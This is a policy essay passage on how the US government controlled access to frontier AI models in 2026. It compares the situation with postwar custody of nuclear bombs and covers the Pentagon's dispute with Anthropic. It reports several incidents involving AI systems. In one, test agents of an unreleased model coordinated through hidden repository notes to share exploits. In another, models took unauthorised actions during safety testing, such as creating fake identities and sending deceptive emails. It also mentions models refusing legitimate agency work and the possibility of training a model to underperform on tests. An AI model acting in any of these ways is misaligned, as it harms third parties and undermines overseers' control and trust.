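The clearinghouse opened in July under the name Gold Eagle. The White House (2026) announced it as a system for collecting reports of software flaws and getting them fixed, using the government's "existing authorities and resources". The announcement contains nothing about who may use a model.

That week, CNBC reported that the administration was taking over decisions on who could join Glasswing and Daybreak. The Next Web's account of the report cites two people familiar with the matter. Only one of them seems to have said that Gold Eagle would make those decisions, judging by the summary in Quartz (2026). The White House disputed the report, with an official saying that companies take part voluntarily and that Washington gives no "approvals for AI releases", according to The Next Web.

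The denial does not fully address the claim, because CNBC's sources described approval of partners and the official was talking about approval of releases. There is little doubt that the government is involved in the partner lists. Trump's order provides for officials and developers to choose trusted partners together, and Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government to give more Glasswing partners access to Mythos 5. It is uncertain whether officials can veto a partner the developer wants, and the evidence that they can is a second-hand report of anonymous sources.

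### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that the voluntary framework was final, but it did not release the text or say when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The next day, officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies.

Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people briefed on those meetings. They told Axios (*Scoop*, 4 August 2026) that it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art capabilities" and "national security risks", and that neither term is clearly defined. The framework does not cover open models. Officials from several offices conduct the review and encouraged companies to submit versions close to public release.

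Some of the reported terms resemble custody. During the 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of everyone who used it, and employees would have only limited access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If she is right, the review would briefly do two of an AEC vault's jobs, restricting access and keeping records. But unlike a bomb core, the model might also exist on the developer's other servers, and it is unclear who would run the secure environment.

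The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what the public did not know about it, including which models it covers, who has seen it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

OpenAI and Anthropic released new models to the public in November. By December the June restrictions had ended, but Commerce had kept the option of reimposing controls on Anthropic. As long as the framework is secret, outsiders depend on the companies and on leaks to learn whether a model went through the review and what officials asked for.

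### What the government controlled

The steps that Washington took in 2026 had very different legal foundations.

| Step | What it affected | Legal authority |
|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements, before June | Government testers' access to models | The companies' consent |
| Executive Order 14409, 2 June | What agencies had to set up, and what developers could choose to join | The President's general authority; the order cites no particular statute as its basis |
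| Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12–30 June | Foreigners' access, and in practice everybody's | The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and export regulations |
| GPT-5.6 preview, 26 June to 9 July | The release date and the first customers | None; OpenAI agreed to a request |
| Gold Eagle, July | Repair of software flaws, and reportedly partner lists | The June order and agencies' existing powers |
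| Framework, August | Government access before release, and reportedly staff access during the review | The June order, with voluntary participation |

Officials influenced when models went on sale, which customers got them first and whether foreigners could use them. They had much less influence over copies of the weights. Lutnick's letter covered sending the models themselves abroad, but he did not take possession of the weights, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that he asked Anthropic to count, move or delete its copies.

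None of the steps restricted training either. A developer waiting for permission to sell one model could train the next one in the meantime, and a delay of two or three weeks would hardly slow it down.

The government placed only limited restrictions on internal use. The June letter barred Anthropic's foreign employees from both models, but its American employees could legally keep using them. According to Tech Policy Press, the 26 June letter let the foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. The framework's reported limits on staff access would go further, but would last only as long as the review.

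That review would also come late in a model's development. Nolan reports that OpenAI's researchers traced the July attack on Hugging Face to early May, when AI agents in tests of an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The agents later used the repository to share partial exploits and divide up work. An official who first saw the model when it was nearly ready for release would have arrived after this coordination had begun.

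Government testing has risks too. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, with internet access and some safeguards switched off. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as creating fake identities on the software site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. The US government had restricted both models weeks earlier because of who might use them, but these actions happened while a government body was studying their safety.

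Leaving out open models creates another gap, because it excludes the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most. Concentrating on closed models makes some sense, since nobody can delay the release of copies once an American company has published a model's weights. The government had the most influence over a few American companies that were already cooperating with it.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

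Critics on both left and right argue that the voluntary programme is in practice a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it de facto involuntary licensing and argues that nobody knows what a company has to do to get a licence, and that even the administration did not know what safety standards would satisfy it.

Adam Conner makes the fullest case in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). He accepts that some government might legitimately have restricted Mythos, but objects that after the US government had forced Anthropic's models off the market, any request to another developer carried an implied threat. He argues that the programme's voluntary status therefore means little, because a company that refuses can expect something worse.

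Lutnick's letter required an "individually-validated license" for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and threatened penalties. For 18 days, Anthropic was therefore under an ordinary licensing requirement, not just a de facto one, at least for foreign users. The official claim that no permission is needed does not describe what happened to Anthropic in June.

GPT-5.6 is a harder case. Conner is probably right that OpenAI had Anthropic's experience in mind, since the White House request came less than two weeks after Lutnick's letter. But a source told Axios that OpenAI began working with the administration on the release before Anthropic withdrew its models. Fear of export controls therefore cannot explain all of OpenAI's cooperation. The company may also have wanted to influence the framework while officials were still writing it.

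The charge is hardest to judge for the period since August. The November releases are consistent with voluntary participation, but also with officials having a veto and choosing not to use it. A better test would be for a leading developer to release a very capable model without the review. If the government did nothing, the programme would be voluntary in practice as well as on paper.

Some of Trump's allies had a different complaint. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, warned that the United States could lose its lead if it restricted access to the best American models, as Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported. His argument depends on how long restrictions last. The June limits delayed wide access by less than three weeks, much less than the several months by which open-weight models trail closed ones, but repeated delays of unknown length would make it harder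 for companies to plan their releases.

### Secret rules and a statutory custodian

The AEC also kept secrets, including the number of bombs it held. But anyone could read the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which set out what the AEC had to guard, who could order it to hand over a weapon and how the military could appeal against its decisions. The Act also required the Senate to confirm the commissioners, and the AEC to report to Congress twice a year and keep a joint committee of both houses fully informed. In 2026, the rules on access to frontier models are secret, and no single agency is responsible for applying them.

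Trump's order required secrecy only for the benchmarks, and there is a reasonable case for keeping them classified. A developer that knew the exact tests could train a model to score below the threshold, and the tests might reveal weaknesses in important systems. These reasons do not apply to the definition of a covered model, the criteria for choosing trusted partners or the procedure for challenging a decision.

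The secrecy also favours companies that have seen the rules. Nolan reports that smaller developers fear customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved, and that some companies working with open weights do not know whether they could submit a model. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that a coalition from the left and right wanted the text published.

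Conner also worries about political favouritism. He imagines an administration letting the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. He has no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would struggle to detect it because neither the criteria for access nor a list of partners has been published.

Anthropic also wants a law, although it would be one of the companies regulated. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Conner wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. Under such a law, officials would have clearer authority to stop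 a release than they had in June, but they would have to explain their reasons and defend them in court.

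## Civilian and military lessons that survive the differences

A comparison between two technologies can be useful even when the institutions that governed one would not work for the other. Hatz reached this conclusion in 2025 after reviewing 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz argues that much of this work does not depend on close similarity between the technologies, although critics often dismiss it because AI is general-purpose, mostly in private hands and hard to detect. Some authors borrow concepts, as Hendrycks and colleagues did when they adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals deter each other by threatening to attack AI infrastructure. Others draw warnings, as Boudreaux and colleagues did when they traced the failure of the Baruch Plan, an early American proposal for international control of atomic energy,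 to Soviet suspicion that it would lock in American dominance.

Hatz included only works that engaged with nuclear history and made recommendations for AI, so her sample leaves out anyone who considered the comparison and abandoned it. The review is good evidence of how scholars use nuclear history but weaker evidence that using it leads to good policy. Still, she is right that learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI can be useful. For custody, that means asking which lessons about civilians and soldiers depended on a scarce object that only one side could hold.

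### Assertive and delegative control

In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), the political scientist Peter Feaver distinguishes two ways for civilians to control nuclear weapons. Under assertive control, civilians run part of the operation themselves, for example by holding the weapons or the codes that arm them. Under delegative control, they set the policy and trust officers to carry it out. The AEC's custody of the bombs in 1947 was strongly assertive. The transfers of the 1950s delegated much of that control to the military, and permissive action links later returned some of it to civilians.

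Feaver calls this problem the "always/never" dilemma. Leaders want weapons that always work when a legitimate order arrives and never work otherwise, but a measure that serves one aim often harms the other. Suppose a lock jams once in every 100 authorised attempts, and an intruder has a one-in-ten chance of defeating it. Three such locks in a row, if independent, would cut the intruder's chance to one in 1,000 but also block about 3% of authorised attempts. A president worried about a rogue officer would probably want all three locks, while a general expecting a surprise attack might want none.

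An AI model raises the same problem in a different form. People use it constantly, so even a small rate of wrongful refusals causes trouble every day. "Never" also has to cover more, because a model that acts as an agent can make a harmful mistake that nobody ordered.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Both halves of the dilemma appeared in the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic over its Claude models. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a detailed account. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and a national security version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms let them use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

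In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of domestic surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 9 January, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

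The two men met on 24 February. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power over" the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied both that Claude was too dangerous to buy and that the Pentagon could not do without it.

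Anthropic refused. On the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and on 3 March he formally designated it a supply-chain risk. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memorandum justified the designation, emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

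Hegseth made the two designations under different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which disagreed. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority thought that designation was reasonable after Anthropic's refusal and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

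| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A procurement law from 2010 on sabotage of national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Interim ruling | 26 March: blocked the designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | 8 April: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |

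Nobody disputed that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers. The legal dispute was over whether it could also declare one a security risk and, in the San Francisco case, whether the government could cut that company off from other agencies and contractors.

The appeals case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic had asked the full court on 13 October to rehear it. The panel had relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading of the 2018 Act, and Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that Congress's own words point to different threats. Vincent (2026) reported for the defence news site DefenseScoop that a bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported a rehearing, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". Morse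 (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small number of cases to base a forecast on.

The Pentagon moved to replace Anthropic's Claude without waiting for the courts. OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the "safety layer" in that agreement "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a rival's contract. By June, the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). On 31 August it announced that it was adding ChatGPT and Grok to its GenAI.mil platform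 (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). In September it expected to have all its classified AI work off Claude by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

### Custodians need their own experts

In the last week of May 1948, the AEC's commissioners and the Military Liaison Committee met in New Mexico to discuss who should keep the atomic stockpile. They spent two days watching soldiers train and visiting storage sites. On the third day, Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, made the case for the AEC. According to the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), he argued that the bombs were complex and needed regular inspection and testing, and that highly skilled people doing this work would also see how to improve them. He believed the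 military could not become qualified to do that.

General Kenneth Nichols, who led the armed forces' atomic weapons organisation, replied the next day that nobody could rely on the bomb unless the men who would use it in battle had handled, assembled and repaired it. The committee's chairman, Donald Carpenter, suggested a compromise in which the military would take custody and do everything except study the weapons for possible improvements, and the AEC would have access to them for that purpose. David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman, refused.

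Truman sided with the AEC that July, but Bradbury's low opinion of the soldiers' abilities did not hold up well. By 1950, the armed forces had about 1,500 people trained to inspect and maintain the stockpile. Bradbury and Nichols did agree that whoever held the bombs had to understand them, but the AEC's expertise was a good reason for civilian custody only as long as the military lacked it.

The Pentagon's case against Anthropic showed a lack of that understanding. In a four-page memorandum that was the government's entire written justification, Michael warned that Claude could "drift", getting worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and might contain backdoors. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic had no backdoor access. A deployed Claude model does not change, and cloud companies and the Pentagon test each new one before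 anyone uses it in operations. The government did not explain in its records why those tests would be insufficient, and its lawyers eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

The appeals judges had a broader concern about the model's unpredictability. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Gregory Katsas said that the Pentagon would still be worried about an unpredictable model even if Anthropic had no kill switch, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). They were right that nobody can fully predict how a large model will behave, but this is equally true of the models replacing Claude. How often each model fails at a particular military task would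 have been a better basis for choosing between them than officials' trust in the supplier.

A custodian needs expertise whether it holds bombs or AI models, because that need never depended on scarcity. The AEC's way of meeting it is harder to copy, since the AEC's own laboratories had designed the bombs, whereas most of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that make them. A government custodian would have to hire some of those people or arrange regular access to their work. It would also have to start testing again with every new model.

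### Pressure for readiness

The military's most persistent argument for custody was about time. In November 1947, General Lewis Brereton, then chairman of the Liaison Committee, told Lilienthal that the armed forces needed custody of completed bombs to be ready to use them at all times. Lilienthal kept the bombs but made small, reasonable concessions. By mid-April 1948, the two sides had agreed on how to transfer bombs in an emergency and were training military technicians faster. In June, Lilienthal admitted that the AEC could not keep custody of weapons at overseas bases. Days later, after the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin, Truman sent B-29 bombers to England and West Germany, but the atomic bombs stayed in the United States.

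Even Truman's refusal to transfer the stockpile that July helped prepare the military to take it over. Planners responded by speeding up the emergency procedures, and the service chiefs ordered their atomic weapons organisation to train enough people to assume full custody if the President ever agreed. On 14 June 1950, he approved the permanent transfer of 90 bomb assemblies without nuclear parts for training, partly because only frequent practice could show that crews could assemble bombs as fast as the war plans required. When the Korean War began later that month, the military already had trained people and practised procedures, and mainly lacked the nuclear components.

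Michael's complaint about Anthropic resembles Brereton's about the AEC. In a court declaration, he said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. This would have resembled the AEC's release procedure, but with a private company giving the release. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role in operations beyond its usage limits. Even so, an officer with minutes to act would understandably not want to have to call a supplier.

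Courts find this argument harder to resist in wartime. When the appeals court let the designation stand in April, it called the harm to Anthropic a "relatively contained risk". It was more worried about judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

The separation of holder and user depended on a physical object, while the pressure for readiness does not, so this lesson is weaker for AI. When the AEC refused to release a bomb, the Air Force did not have one. After Anthropic delivers a model, it can withhold only the next version, and the Pentagon can use another company's product instead. To recreate the separation, the government would need an artificial barrier, such as encrypted weights that the Pentagon could not run without a key held by another agency.

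Such a barrier would probably last only if it delayed users very little. The permissive action link met this condition because a crew could enter the code well before it needed the weapon. The civilian custodians the AEC posted to warships proved impractical. For AI, the equivalent of entering the code early would be to settle permissions in advance for whole categories of task, so that nobody has to request an exception during an operation.

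### Possession and permission

Truman treated holding the bombs and using them as separate decisions. When he first released nuclear components to the military in April 1951, he made the Air Force's chief of staff his personal representative for their custody. Gordon Dean, the AEC's chairman, left the White House with the firm impression that Truman would consult the State Department and the AEC before deciding to use the weapons. The military eventually held nearly the whole stockpile but still needed the President's authority to use it.

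Formally, the Pentagon was in a similar position with Claude. It had the model on its own classified network but lacked Anthropic's permission for two uses. But unlike the President, Anthropic had almost no means of enforcing its limits, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described as purely contractual.

Using a nuclear weapon is a single event that the whole world would notice. People use a model through a huge number of requests, and one that contributes to mass surveillance may look like ordinary intelligence work. Permission to use a model therefore has to be set out in general rules, and somebody has to check whether users follow them.

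The legal distinction still holds without a scarce object, but it is harder to enforce because a user who has the weights may not need anything else from whoever sets the rules. Good records would have to provide some of the control that a lock provides over a physical object. Claude Gov already has a tool that scores prompts for risk, although Anthropic cannot read the scores and the tool cannot block anything. An independent inspector within the government could review a sample of the highest-scoring prompts. Because the review would happen after the fact, it would not slow an operation or give the supplier any part in it.

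### Whether suppliers should set limits

Amodei and Hegseth agree that the Pentagon, not private companies, should make military decisions. Amodei said so publicly on 26 February, the day before the deadline. They disagree about whether a company makes such a decision when it sells a model but rules out certain uses.

The main argument for leaving the limits to elected officials is accountability, because voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. More limits might also follow. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", Axios reported. People who like Anthropic's two limits might object to a supplier that refused to help defend an ally.

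Katsas's opinion warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Models do sometimes refuse legitimate work. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners dealt with the problem. But those refusals came from the model's behavior, and removing two clauses from a contract would not have prevented them. An early Lawfare analysis found serious legal flaws in what Trump and Hegseth did, but accepted that, from the government's perspective, Claude raised some real concerns about reliability.

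Limits set by suppliers have two advantages. First, a developer knows a great deal about how its model fails. Amodei told Michael in January that Anthropic's proposals came from that knowledge and were not an attempt to second-guess military operations. Second, a company can refuse openly when officials who answer to the President might not. A group of 38 people working in AI told the San Francisco court that punishing Anthropic would discourage debate among those best placed to recognise "catastrophic misuse".

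Anthropic's two limits deserve different answers. The limit on autonomous warfare rested largely on a claim about reliability, and a developer has useful evidence about that. The Pentagon could test the claim, and the limit could end if later models proved reliable enough. The limit on domestic surveillance raises a mainly political question about how much the government may watch its own citizens, and a software company has no special right to settle it. Hegseth's clause permitting "all lawful uses" doesn't settle it either, because it relies on existing statutes, which, if Amodei is right, Congress wrote without this kind of surveillance in mind. The best response would be for Congress to update the law.

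Until it does, a supplier's refusal is a useful warning but provides little lasting protection. The AEC was the only source of American bombs, while the Pentagon had three other AI suppliers ready to replace Anthropic. Refusing was also expensive. Anthropic told the San Francisco court that the government's measures could cut its defence-related revenue by 50% to 100% and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A smaller company, or one that depended more on military contracts, might have given in without the public hearing about it.

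### Information for Congress and liaison bodies

Senator Arthur Vandenberg wrote the amendment that created the Military Liaison Committee. He said it would be unsatisfactory to have "a single closed door to the military liaison or congressional committee". The 1946 Act also required a military officer to run the AEC's Division of Military Application, so the armed forces had someone inside the agency as well as a committee watching it.

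The military did not always share information as freely with the AEC. In November 1947, Lilienthal complained that nobody had told the AEC about a coming training exercise with atomic weapons, so it had no chance to send observers. When the military asked for many more bombs in 1949, Lilienthal thought the AEC had seen no evidence to justify the increase. He had hoped that a special committee would give the AEC and the State Department a say, but came to suspect that the defence secretary, Louis Johnson, did not intend to let them into military planning. The AEC had custody of every American atomic bomb but lacked the information to judge how many the country needed.

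Congress made better use of its access, since permissive action links came out of its joint committee's 1960 visit to Europe.

Congress learned much less about the Anthropic designation. The law that Judge Lin considered requires the defence secretary to notify the relevant committees and explain his reasons. He may use the law only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, but Hegseth's letters to the committees did not describe any that he had considered. Anthropic saw the documents behind the designation only after it sued. The lawsuit also revealed many details of how Claude runs on classified networks, including who tests it and who can see the prompts. But a lawsuit is a poor substitute for regular oversight because it takes months and covers only the questions the parties raise.

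Vandenberg's principle applies even when there is no scarce object to control, and it matters more in that case. In 1947, Truman learned most of what he needed to know about the stockpile from a single number. Overseers of AI could not rely on one number and would need test results, reports of failures, contract terms and some record of how agencies use the models.

The works that Hatz reviewed give reasons to doubt the value of secrecy, which is the usual objection to sharing so much. Ord describes how Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's security, and Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy can severely damage an organisation's ability to deliberate. Some secrecy is still necessary, since a report on a model's failures could help an attacker. But a committee can investigate a failure without receiving the weights, so informing Congress doesn't require making another copy that someone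 could steal.

### A custodian under the President

Civilian custody restrained the generals but not the President, who could order the AEC to hand over weapons whenever he judged that national defence required it. Truman's refusal to do so in 1948 was his own choice, and he told his defence secretary, James Forrestal, that he might reconsider, perhaps after the autumn elections. In 1951, the AEC's commissioners expected their chairman, Gordon Dean, to have a chance to advise Truman before any transfer of nuclear weapons. Dean somehow found out that the Joint Chiefs had asked for some, and he called the White House. Truman invited him over on 6 April, but had already decided to approve the transfer.

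By then, the armed forces had a civilian head as well. The National Security Act of 1947 created the post of Secretary of Defense and barred anyone who had been an active-duty officer in the previous ten years from holding it. Disputes over custody were therefore between two civilian-led agencies that answered to the same President.

Civilian agencies were just as obedient in 2026. On the day of Trump's order against Anthropic, the government's personnel office blocked access to Claude and its central purchasing agency began withdrawing Anthropic's models. The AEC's successors also complied. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which inherited the AEC's regulatory work, the next day turned down a request to authorise a Claude model. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which now looks after the country's nuclear warheads, issued Anthropic with stop-work orders. A civilian agency with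 custody of frontier models would probably have carried out a presidential order about them just as quickly.

The White House soon became friendlier to Anthropic. By mid-April, senior officials were discussing ways to work with the company on its Mythos model, and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had reportedly begun deploying it. But the administration made this change itself. The effective resistance came from outside the executive branch, when Anthropic sued and Judge Lin blocked the President's ban. Even that protection was uncertain, because the appeals court gave the Pentagon much more deference over the other designation.

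This lesson applies to AI in full, because possession of a scarce object never gave the AEC any power over the President. A custodian that could refuse him would need independence that the AEC did not have, and giving unelected officials a veto over an elected leader would raise a democratic objection. Congress could instead write some limits into law and let the courts enforce them. For nuclear weapons, the main argument against involving more people is that a president may have only minutes to respond to an attack. Few decisions about what the government may do with AI are that urgent. The Pentagon and Anthropic negotiated over two contract clauses for months, long enough for a congressional committee to hold hearings on them.
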